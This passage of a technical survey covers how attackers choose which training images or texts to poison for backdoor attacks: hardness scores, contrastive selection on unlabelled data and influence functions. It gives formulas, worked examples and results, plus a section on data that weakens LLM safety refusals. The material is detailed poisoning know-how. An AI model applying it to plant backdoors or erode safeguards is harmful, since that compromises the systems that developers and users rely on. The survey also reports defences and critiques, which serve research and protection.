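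where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the $k$ target-class images nearest to $x$. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. With $k=3$, an image whose neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.2, and one whose neighbours have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.6. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the oddest members of the class. This needs no training at all. The score is only a rough substitute for hardness, since its correlation with the full-information measure was 0.50.

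The second method uses out-of-distribution data, meaning images unrelated to the victim's task. The attacker mixes them with the target class, trains a surrogate on the mixture and poisons the target-class images with the highest loss. The attacker can label the unrelated images as one class or keep their original classes.

The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. This attacker could not compute the loss in the last row, which comes from a surrogate trained on all ten classes.

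| Selection | Small patch | Blended picture | Faint stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0% | 37.6% | 60.5% |
| Pretrained network, trained without labels | 91.7% | 52.9% | 80.6% |
| Pretrained network, trained with labels | 92.1% | 60.9% | 85.4% |
| Surrogate, unrelated images as one class | 80.8% | 57.3% | 79.1% |
| Surrogate, unrelated images in several classes | 81.3% | 56.9% | 80.8% |
| Loss, full dataset | 87.6% | 58.2% | 80.8% |

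Every method beat random selection by at least 15 points. Selecting with the network pretrained on labelled photographs also worked better than selecting by loss computed on the full dataset, so the attacker lost little by not seeing the other classes. The gain over random selection remained when the attacker held only a fifth of the target class. With 250 poisoned images and the striped trigger, the ASR was 68.9%, compared with 45.3% for random selection and 76.4% when the attacker had the whole class.

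The results were weaker on a dataset of German traffic signs. Selection with a pretrained network still beat random selection in every test, but usually by less than 10 points, and the patch attack's ASR never exceeded 22%. Selection with the surrogate that kept the unrelated images in separate classes was sometimes worse than random selection, including in all six tests with the blended and striped triggers where the victim had a different architecture from the surrogate. A likely reason is that telling a speed-limit sign from a church or a garbage truck is easy, and learning to do so does little to reveal which signs are hard to tell from other signs.

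### Easy examples can ruin a strong attack

Nguyen and colleagues also tested selection with Narcissus, a clean-label attack that computes an especially effective trigger and normally adds it to random images. With 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 56.2% for random images, 89.7% for the hardest images and 13.1% for the easiest.

The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Narcissus had an attack success rate of 90.4% with random images, 95.8% with hard ones and only 1.9% with easy ones. A strong trigger apparently needs only some hard images in the poison set, and a random draw from this dataset usually includes enough.

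*A Set of Generalized Components* reports an even smaller attack, in which Narcissus reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 with just two poisoned images chosen by weighted forgetting counts. The paper doesn't report a comparable result for two randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

### Three rules for text

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, applied the idea to models that sort text into two classes. The attacker trains a surrogate on the full training set, by default a version of the language model BERT, and records the probability $p$ that it gives to the target label for each text that really has that label. With a poison budget of $k$ texts, the rules are:

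- Minimum: choose the $k$ texts with the lowest $p$.
- Above50: discard texts with $p < 0.5$, then choose the $k$ lowest of the rest.
- Below50: discard texts with $p > 0.5$, then choose the $k$ highest of the rest.

Suppose six texts have probabilities 0.03, 0.20, 0.46, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.98, and the budget is two. Minimum selects 0.03 and 0.20, the texts the surrogate misclassifies most confidently. Above50 selects 0.52 and 0.61, which it classifies correctly with little confidence. Below50 selects 0.46 and 0.20, the texts it misclassifies least confidently.

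Kirci and Gursoy poisoned 2% of three datasets: long film reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and online comments that may contain hate speech. They used four kinds of trigger (an inserted sentence, inserted words, a writing style and a sentence structure) and four victim models (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and an older type, LSTM), for a total of 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and model.

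| Rule | Average ASR, all 48 | Times best (ties included) | Average ASR, DistilBERT and LSTM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.2% | 8 | 53.7% |
| Minimum | 67.7% | 24 | 68.7% |
| Above50 | 55.2% | 11 | 62.1% |
| Below50 | 53.1% | 9 | 61.2% |

The last column, calculated from the individual results, is included because some training runs seem to have failed. In six of the 48 runs with random selection, the ASR was exactly zero and clean accuracy was either 49.9%, no better than guessing between two labels, or exactly 86.0%. The 86.0% figure recurs in the hate-speech runs and may come from a model that always gives the most common label. If these models learned nothing, they could not have learned the backdoor either. Only one Minimum run had a zero of this kind, so the failures exaggerate the benefit of selection. In the 24 combinations with DistilBERT and the LSTM, where clean accuracy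 was always normal, Minimum's advantage over random selection is 15 points, compared with 25 overall. Nearly all of that advantage comes from DistilBERT, and the gain is only about three points for the LSTM, which differs most from the BERT surrogate.

Minimum did better than the two rules that pick borderline cases, which suggests that confident errors matter more than indecision. But the pattern varied by dataset. On single review sentences with BERT as the victim, Below50 did worse than random selection for all four triggers. BERT may have misclassified too few of its own training sentences to fill the budget, which would have made the poison set smaller than intended.

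### When the hard example is a labelling error

Real datasets contain mislabelled examples, which tend to score as hard by any of these measures. An attacker who ranks the "truck" class by hardness may therefore find a mislabelled frog near the top. The frog is ideal for the attack because it works like a dirty-label example, although the attacker never changed its label.

Data cleaners also look for hard examples. An attacker who selects by loss, or by the Minimum rule, starts from nearly the same list of images that Turner and colleagues inspected when they screened for dirty-label poison. A reviewer checking that list would remove the mislabeled frog but probably keep an odd-looking truck, since its label is correct, provided the trigger is hard to see. An automatic filter that deletes the images with the highest losses would remove both. The filter would also sacrifice some accuracy,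 because Toneva and colleagues found that often-forgotten images generally matter more for accuracy than the rest.

The attacker can respond by accepting easier examples. Above50 does this by excluding every text that the surrogate misclassifies. In the 24 combinations without failed runs, its ASR was about seven points lower than Minimum's. Turner and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their altered images. Stronger alterations raised the ASR but made the labels less plausible, so Turner and colleagues kept the strength low enough that every image they inspected still matched its label.

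Some developers filter training data by keeping hard examples and discarding easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that discarded 20% to 30% of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in this way with almost no loss of performance. A developer who filtered a poisoned dataset like this would tend to keep the examples the attacker chose to poison.

Evidence is mixed on whether automatic defences are more likely to remove hard examples. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) objects that earlier selection methods ignored resistance to defences, but Nguyen and colleagues tested several methods that search training data for poisoned images. One, called spectral signatures, looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activations. With the patch trigger, it caught 33% of randomly chosen poisoned images and 58% of those chosen with a pretrained network. With the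 blended trigger, it caught 76% of the randomly chosen images and 53% of those chosen with the network. In every case it also discarded about half of the clean images. For comparison, discarding half of the data at random would have caught about 50% of the poisoned images.

A newer detector, ASSET, gave the clearest evidence that an attacker's selection method can make poisoned images easier to detect. With the striped trigger, it found 70% of the poisoned images after random selection and 98% after selection by loss against unrelated images, while wrongly flagging more than half of the clean images. It found only 33% of the poisoned images chosen with a pretrained network. These tests cover detectors built to find backdoors, not a reviewer checking for wrong labels, which is the kind of cleaning most likely to remove a mislabelled frog.

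## Contrastive criteria: similar to each other, different from the rest

Choosing hard examples within a class only works for an attacker who knows which examples belong to it. An attacker without labels first has to find a group of images that share a class, and a contrastive criterion is one way to do that. It is a score that subtracts one similarity from another, such as how much the chosen images resemble each other minus how much they resemble the images left out. (Lee and colleagues also subtract, but they compare a triggered example with a neutralised copy of itself.)

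Contrastive learning is a way of training models, separate from the contrastive criteria for choosing examples to poison. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes it as teaching a model to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar embeddings. A common version for unlabelled images uses two altered copies of each picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured. Training makes the embeddings of the two copies more similar to each other and less similar to those of other pictures.

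An attack on a model trained this way need not use a contrastive criterion. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million captioned images by pairing triggered pictures with captions that mentioned the target, and reached an ASR of about 50%. They did not score the pictures by similarity. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked models that sort unlabelled images into groups. They sampled the poison set instead of scoring candidates, and in their experiments with several triggers they used the images' true classes to assign the triggers.

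Attacks on contrastive learning still depend on which images carry the trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* that earlier poisoning attacks had limited success because they relied on a fragile association between the trigger and the target object, formed only because the two appear together. An attacker without labels cannot easily make them appear together.

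### Finding a hidden class

Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who hosts an unofficial copy of a public dataset, such as a collection of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. The attacker has every image but lacks the expertise to label them. The victim downloads the copy and trains an encoder (a network that produces embeddings) on it without labels. The victim then trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of a smaller, labelled set.

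In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 6% of CIFAR-10 or 0.6% of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Both amounts equal about 60% of one class, so this attack needs far more poison than most of the attacks on labelled data.

Wang and colleagues check whether the examples in a poison set share a class by computing the class consistency rate, the fraction of the set that comes from its most common class. The attacker cannot compute this rate. With random selection, it was 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on ImageNet-100, and the attack success rate (ASR) was close to chance.

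The first method uses K-means to sort the images into $K$ clusters of similar embeddings. On CIFAR-10, the clusters ranged from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and the larger ones tended to mix more classes. The attacker therefore poisons a random selection from the smallest cluster that exceeds the poison budget. Setting $K$ to the true number of classes usually worked best. An attacker who doesn't know that number can estimate it, and one common method gave 11 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

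The weakness of K-means is its random starting point, which can lead to different clusters each time. With ten clusters, the class consistency rate averaged 82% but varied widely between runs, sometimes falling to about 20%. Without labels, the attacker has no direct way to tell a good run from a bad one.

### The mutual-information argument

Wang and colleagues used information theory to derive a criterion that did not depend on a lucky starting point. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between an image $X$ and its embedding $Z$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

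1. Poisoning adds a new feature to the dataset. Let $B$ be 1 for an image that carries the trigger and 0 for any other image.
2. The backdoor works if the model learns this feature, and the model learns it more easily if it is closely related to what training already captures.
3. Training without labels makes $Z$ carry as much information about $X$ as possible. The attacker should therefore choose the poison set to maximise the information that $X$, $Z$ and $B$ share, which is $I(X;Z;B) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid B)$.
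4. A well-trained encoder keeps nearly all the information in the image, so $I(X;Z) \approx H(X)$, where $H(X)$ is the total uncertainty about the image. The quantity to maximise then becomes

$$I(X;B) = H(X) - H(X \mid B)$$

5. This is large when $H(X \mid B)$ is small, meaning that knowing whether an image is poisoned leaves little uncertainty about it. The attacker should therefore split the data into two groups whose members are as alike as possible.

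The fourth step is the weakest. Contrastive learning teaches an encoder to ignore cropping and changes of colour, so the encoder discards some information. Taken literally, the step also removes any reason to prefer one poison set to another. The image alone determines whether it is in the poison set, so $I(X;B)$ equals $H(B)$, which depends only on how many images the attacker poisons. At a poisoning rate of 6%, $H(B)$ is 0.33 bits for every set, including a random one.

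The argument is stronger if the encoder loses information, because the shared information in step 3 is then $I(Z;B)$, which measures how well the embedding predicts whether an image is poisoned and does differ between sets. The argument also works with labels, using the mutual information between the class and $B$. For ten equally common classes and a 6% poisoning rate, this mutual information is 0.23 bits if all the poison is in one class and zero if the attacker spreads it evenly. The derivation is therefore better read as a reason to try a similarity score than as a proof that the score is right.

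### From a whole set to one anchor

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a formula modelled on the loss used in contrastive learning. After some simplification, they call the result total contrastive similarity (TCS). For a poison set $S$ of $M$ images it is

$$\mathrm{TCS}(S) = \sum_{x \in S}\sum_{x^{+} \in S} f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+}) \;-\; \sum_{x \in S}\sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^{\top} f(x')$$

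where $f(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and $N_x$ contains the $M$ images outside $S$ that are most similar to $x$. If every embedding has length 1, each product is a cosine similarity. The first sum measures how alike the poisoned images are, and the second measures how closely they resemble their nearest neighbours outside the set. Using only the nearest outsiders saves time and costs little: the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 88.2% with TCS and 87.9% with the fuller formula.

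TCS scores a whole set, and finding the best set is computationally infeasible. The shortcut is to consider only one set for each image. The attacker treats each image in turn as an anchor and sorts all images by their similarity to it, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, counting the anchor itself. The anchor's score is the sum of the $M$ highest similarities minus the sum of the next $M$:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j(x) - \sum_{j=M+1}^{2M} s_j(x)$$

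The attacker then finds the anchor with the highest score and poisons the $M$ images nearest to it. Here are two invented anchors with a budget of $M = 2$:

| Anchor | Four highest similarities | Nearest two | Next two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| B | 1.00, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 0.08 |

B's group is tighter, but A scores much higher. A and its neighbour are far from all the other images, so they plausibly form a separate group. B has many other images nearby, so ending its group at two images is arbitrary, and the nearby images might belong to several classes.

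The method scores every image as an anchor, but it selects one anchor and its neighbours because the $M$ highest-scoring anchors might come from several classes. It therefore chooses images as a set while doing only as many calculations as a ranking needs. However, it checks similarity only to the anchor, so two images that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor may have a similarity of only 0.28 to each other.

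The score can also draw its boundary inside a class. At a 3% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the nearest $2M$ images equal only 60% of a class, so they could all come from the same one. The subtraction would then penalise a large, compact class for its size. At 6%, some of these images must come from other classes. This may be why clustering did better at rates of 3% to 6%, while contrastive selection approached an ASR of 100% at higher rates.

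Nguyen and colleagues' clean-label attacker already knew that all the candidates shared a class, so it could look for the oddest images instead of a tight cluster. An attacker without labels can only infer a shared class from how tightly the images cluster. Yang and colleagues' coverage method spreads the poison set over the whole pool, which suits dirty-label attacks because the attacker supplies the label.

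### What contrastive selection achieved

The table gives attack success rates for four ways of training the victim's encoder. The attacker used an encoder trained with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, to choose the images to poison.

| Dataset | Victim's training | Random | Clustering | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 14.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 9.0% | 44.0% | 62.1% |
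| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 12.2% | 19.7% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 1.17% | 40.30% | 74.46% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Barlow Twins | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |

On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection won every comparison by at least 34 points. It also won when victims were trained with two newer methods, DINO and MoCo v3. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The criterion also works on victims that do not use contrastive learning in the strict sense, such as BYOL and Barlow Twins, which do not push different images apart during training.

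On CIFAR-10, clustering had the higher ASR for two of the four victims, including SimCLR (98.8% to 88.2%). It also lowered accuracy on triggered images more for three of the four, which matters if the attacker only wants to cause errors. But the clustering figures come from a good run, with a class consistency rate of 86.9%. When Wang and colleagues tested a run with a rate of 45.5%, the attack was much weaker.

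Neither half of the contrastive score worked alone on ImageNet-100. Choosing only for similarity within the group gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8%, and choosing only for distance from the rest gave 3.3%, both close to random selection. On CIFAR-10, similarity within the group was enough for an ASR of 82.5%, only six points below that of the full score. A likely reason is that ImageNet-100 has more classes that resemble each other, so a tight group there can easily include examples from several of them. The tight groups on ImageNet-100 had a class consistency rate of only 39%, compared with 98% on CIFAR-10.

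As a benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker access to labels and drew the whole poison set from the class each method had picked from most. They again trained the victim's encoder with SimCLR.

| Dataset | Method that picked the class | ASR without labels | ASR with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 98.8% | 99.6% |
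| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.2% | 95.3% |

The gap between contrastive selection and an attacker with labels is less than one percentage point on ImageNet-100 but seven points on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' claim that the gap is less than one point therefore does not hold on CIFAR-10.

The same figures suggest that the choice of class matters as much as the purity of the set. Contrastive selection beat clustering by 34 points on ImageNet-100, and 21 of those points remain when each poison set comes entirely from a single class. So more than half of the advantage seems to come from selecting a class that was easier to backdoor. The score is not designed to find such a class, and on CIFAR-10 clustering selected the easier one. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, so the exact split is uncertain.

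Results also depend on the encoder the attacker uses to compare images. With a SimCLR victim on CIFAR-10, contrastive selection had an ASR of 97.2% using a BYOL encoder but 59.2% using a Barlow Twins encoder. The ASR of clustering ranged from 84.8% to 98.8%. Contrastive selection worked best with an encoder trained differently from the victim, so how closely the encoder matches the victim may matter less here than whether it groups images by class. Sets chosen with different encoders overlapped by up to 74% when they came from the same class, and not at all when they came from different classes.

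Given a pretrained encoder, selection took about ten seconds on one graphics card. Contrastive selection also worked on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, though its result was only slightly higher than clustering's (73.8% versus 71.3%).

The backdoors were moderately resistant to removal. When the victim fine-tuned the whole encoder on labelled images, instead of only training a classifier on top of it, the ASR of contrastive selection fell from 88.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100. The ASR of clustering fell from 98.8% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.3% to 4.2% on ImageNet-100. PatchSearch, a defence that looks for poisoned images in unlabelled training data and removes them, was more effective on ImageNet-100, where it reduced the ASR to about 2% for both methods.

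### Close to harmful examples, far from safe ones

A contrastive score can also compare each candidate with two fixed sets of reference examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used such a score to study why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a language model more willing to answer harmful requests. The purpose was to audit the data and find the examples responsible, so that developers could leave them out. This effect is not a backdoor, since there is no trigger and nobody alters the examples.

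The harmful references are ten harmful requests with answers that comply. The safe references are the same requests with safe responses, such as refusals. For each example $z$, He and colleagues compute the gradient $g(z)$, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. They scale the gradients to equal length, because otherwise the score favours short examples, and use only the first ten tokens of each response. With $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ as the average gradients of the two reference sets, the score is

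$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, used here as a measure of similarity. Because both reference sets contain the same requests, the subtraction should cancel much of what the requests have in common and leave the difference between complying and refusing. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful average and 0.28 to the safe one, and another has 0.20 and −0.05. The first is closer to the harmful examples, but its score is only 0.02, while the second scores 0.25.

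To test the score, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on the 100 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. They then sent it 520 harmful requests. The table gives the compliance rate, the share of requests for which an automated grader gave the response the top harmfulness rating. (The papers in this line of work call this measure an attack success rate, although there is no trigger.)

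| Score | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful references only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With 100 random examples, the rate was 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful examples put them in the wrong order, since the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones. Subtracting their similarity to safe examples corrected the order in both datasets, though the Dolly results varied considerably between runs.

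Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 mathematics questions picked without the score, the compliance rate was 56.3%, so the score may work partly because it selects such questions. The selected Alpaca examples also weakened three other models more than random ones did, but by smaller margins.

An attacker could also use an audit that ranks examples by the harm they do. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) discusses harmless-looking examples of this kind as a poisoning risk and addresses whether poison would survive the quality filters that developers apply to training data.

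Later audits kept the subtraction but replaced gradients with activations, the model's internal signals as it reads an example. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) look for the layer with the most effect on refusals by slightly strengthening and weakening each layer and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests. Their score, LARF, is an example's similarity to unsafe responses at that layer minus its similarity to safe ones. Here too, the ranking was worse without the comparison to safe responses.

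*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction from refusal to compliance by subtracting the model's average activation when refusing harmful requests from its average when complying with them. It then scores each training response by how much further it lies along this direction than the response the model would have given anyway. An answer the model already gives therefore scores low, however compliant it is.

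Zhang and colleagues compared the methods as filters by removing the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the model's compliance rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 9.5%. After fine-tuning, it was 47.5% without filtering, 34.0% with the gradient score, 18.0% with LARF and 14.5% with DataShield.

The gradient score has been less reliable on newer models. In the LARF experiments, the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked as most harmful did less damage to Llama 3.1 than random examples did, with a HarmBench compliance rate of 12.5% compared with 18.5%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a slight advantage for the score, with 16.5% compared with 14.0% for random examples. On Llama 3, the score clearly beat random selection in both studies.

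Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested the method on a much larger scale, removing 20% of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. After fine-tuning, they measured the success rate of an automated jailbreak, which searches for added text that makes a model comply. For a small Qwen model, the jailbreak succeeded 47.7% of the time without filtering and 46.3% after filtering with the two-sided gradient score. For small Llama and Olmo models, filtering with that score changed the success rate by less than three percentage points, and for Olmo the rate increased.

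Reddy and colleagues did better with a score that uses no safe references. They sorted 43,469 unsafe responses into clusters and compared the gradient of each training example with the cluster centres. Filtering with this score reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 37.0% for the Qwen model, and by about seven points for each of the other two. One possible explanation is that a single average blurs different kinds of harm together, and that either subtracting safe examples or keeping separate clusters helps correct this. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two scores differ in their use of both safe references and clusters.

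## Influence: estimating what one example does to the backdoor

He et al. scored an example by comparing its gradient with the gradients of harmful and safe references. Their score simplifies the influence function, an older statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. An attacker can use the influence function to estimate how a poisoned example would change the model's loss on triggered test inputs, with the attacker's target treated as the correct answer. Difficulty scores measure how strongly an example would change the model, while influence also depends on whether that change would help the backdoor.

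Most later work starts from the version of influence in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which uses two quantities from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss has one number for each model parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is a table of how fast each of these numbers changes as each parameter changes, so it describes the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is high, the model quickly gets worse on its training data as the parameters move away from their trained values.

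### Deriving the formula

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$.

1. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $z_i$. Training now minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)$, and the minimum moves slightly, to $\hat\theta + \Delta$.
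2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$.
3. For a small move, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was the original minimum. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on $z_i$ at $\hat\theta$, this leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon g_i \approx 0$, so $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i$.
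4. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the average loss on triggered test inputs. Moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes that loss by about $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\Delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the example:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

With this sign, a negative influence means that upweighting the example lowers the loss on triggered inputs, which strengthens the backdoor. Some papers, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), add a minus sign to the definition so that a positive score marks a helpful example. This convention makes a ranking of candidates easier to read, so let the influence score be $s_i = -\mathcal{I}_i = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$. The attacker wants the examples with the highest scores.

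If the attacker adds a poisoned copy and keeps the original example, $g_i$ is the gradient of the copy. Replacing the original with the copy also removes the original's effect on the model, so Koh and Liang's formula for an altered example subtracts the gradient of the original from the gradient of the copy.

Here is a model with two parameters, where

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_{\text{test}} = (2, 1)$$

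The attacker is choosing between two candidates. The plain dot product $g_{\text{test}}^{\top} g_i$ leaves out the Hessian.

| Candidate | Gradient $g_i$ | Dot product | $H^{-1}g_i$ | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The dot product ranks A higher because the triggered loss is more sensitive to the first parameter. But the curvature is four times as high for that parameter, so moving it raises the loss on the rest of the training data more. A therefore moves the first parameter only a quarter as far as B moves the second, and B strengthens the backdoor more.

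Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the test image's label seemed to help and every other image seemed to hurt. Many of the images with the same label turned out to be harmful once they included the Hessian.

Their formula for this model also explains why hard examples did well in earlier experiments. An example's influence includes a factor that grows with its training loss, so ambiguous and mislabelled examples can have a lot of influence. Koh and Liang used influence to make almost invisible changes to training images that caused particular errors without a trigger. In one attack, they altered an image showing both a dog and a fish, which was the training image the model was least sure about.

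### Cheaper approximations

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters. A small image classifier with two million parameters has a Hessian with four trillion entries, and the formula requires its inverse. Koh and Liang avoid writing out either matrix by estimating the product $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ in repeated small steps. The attacker needs to estimate this product only once, because $g_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every candidate. Each candidate then requires one gradient and one dot product.

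In deep networks the Hessian often has no inverse, so researchers use damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to each entry on its diagonal. This can change the ranking. In the example above, the scores become $4/(4+\lambda)$ for A and $2/(1+\lambda)$ for B, so A overtakes B when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvatures, each score is approximately the dot product divided by $\lambda$.

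Other methods drop or simplify the Hessian from the start:

- The gradient dot product, $g_{\text{test}}^{\top} g_i$, treats the curvature as equal in every direction.
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. It stops examples with very long gradients from dominating, but it also discards how strongly each example would change the model.
- TRAK compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and combines the results from several trained models.
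- EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled up influence estimates to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million.

A newer alternative needs no Hessian at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take a trained model and generate many slightly different versions of its parameters, favouring versions that still fit the training data. They then measure the covariance between two losses across these versions, meaning how far the losses rise and fall together:

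$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{Bayes}}_i = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\ \ell_{\text{test}}(w)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the varying parameters, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the candidate and $\ell_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the test inputs. If versions that fit the candidate well also tend to produce the target on triggered inputs, training on the candidate should strengthen the backdoor. The covariance captures the same curvature information as the Hessian, because a parameter that the training data tightly constrains varies little between versions. In the two-parameter example, the first parameter would have a variance of 1/4 and the second a variance of 1. The covariances would be 1 for A and 2 for B, the same as their influence scores.

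Kreer and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the losses of models retrained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was more accurate than Bayesian influence on a small language model, probably because good parameter values were harder to sample there. Bayesian influence was about five times slower than EK-FAC on the image classifier but about a hundred times faster on the largest language models tested.

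### Influence-based Fair Selection

Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attack*, built a selection method for dirty-label attacks around the influence function because FUS and representation distance become less effective when the trigger is faint. At a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet-10, the ASR of both methods fell by more than 40% when the strength of a patch trigger was lowered from 4 to 2 on the paper's scale.

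The fainter trigger also made the attack uneven. It worked on images from some classes and mostly failed on others. Wei and colleagues measured this with the variance of the ASR across the $C$ classes,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(a_c - \bar a\right)^2$$

where $a_c$ is the ASR on images from class $c$ and $\bar a$ is the overall ASR. Two classes with ASRs of 90% and 10% give a variance of 0.16, while two classes at 50% give zero, although the average is the same. As the trigger became fainter, this variance grew and FUS took increasingly unequal numbers of images from the classes. Wei and colleagues concluded that unequal selection was weakening the attack.

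Their method, Influence-based Fair Selection (IFS), works as follows.

1. Poison a random set of images and train a surrogate on the resulting dataset.
2. For each class, average the surrogate's internal features over all images to get a prototype, a description of a typical member. Sort the images by their distance from the prototype, divide them into $\eta$ equal groups and keep only the closest group.
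3. Add the trigger to a set of validation images and compute the influence of each remaining candidate on the average loss for these images.
4. Set a separate threshold for each class, so that the same number of images passes in every class.
5. Poison the selected images in place of the previous set, retrain the surrogate and return to step 2. The main experiments used ten rounds.

The published equations seem to contain a sign error. The influence formula has Koh and Liang's minus sign, so examples that help the backdoor get negative values, but the selection rule takes the examples with the highest values. Taken literally, the method would choose the images that help the backdoor least. The text describes examples that lower the triggered loss as having high positive scores, so the method is clearly meant to choose the most helpful ones.

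Using a separate threshold for each class can change which images are chosen when one class has much higher scores than another. Suppose the top two images in one class score 9 and 8, and the top two in another score 3 and 2. An attacker who can poison two images would choose those scoring 9 and 8 from a single ranking, but those scoring 9 and 3 with separate thresholds. The second pair has a lower total score, so choosing it makes sense only if the total is a poor guide to the strength of the attack.

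Pruning, the second step, removes most of the images based on their distance from the prototype. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues set $\eta$ to 30, which removes 97% of the images and leaves about 167 of the 5,000 in each class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker then uses influence to choose 50 of those 167, ruling out the other 70%.

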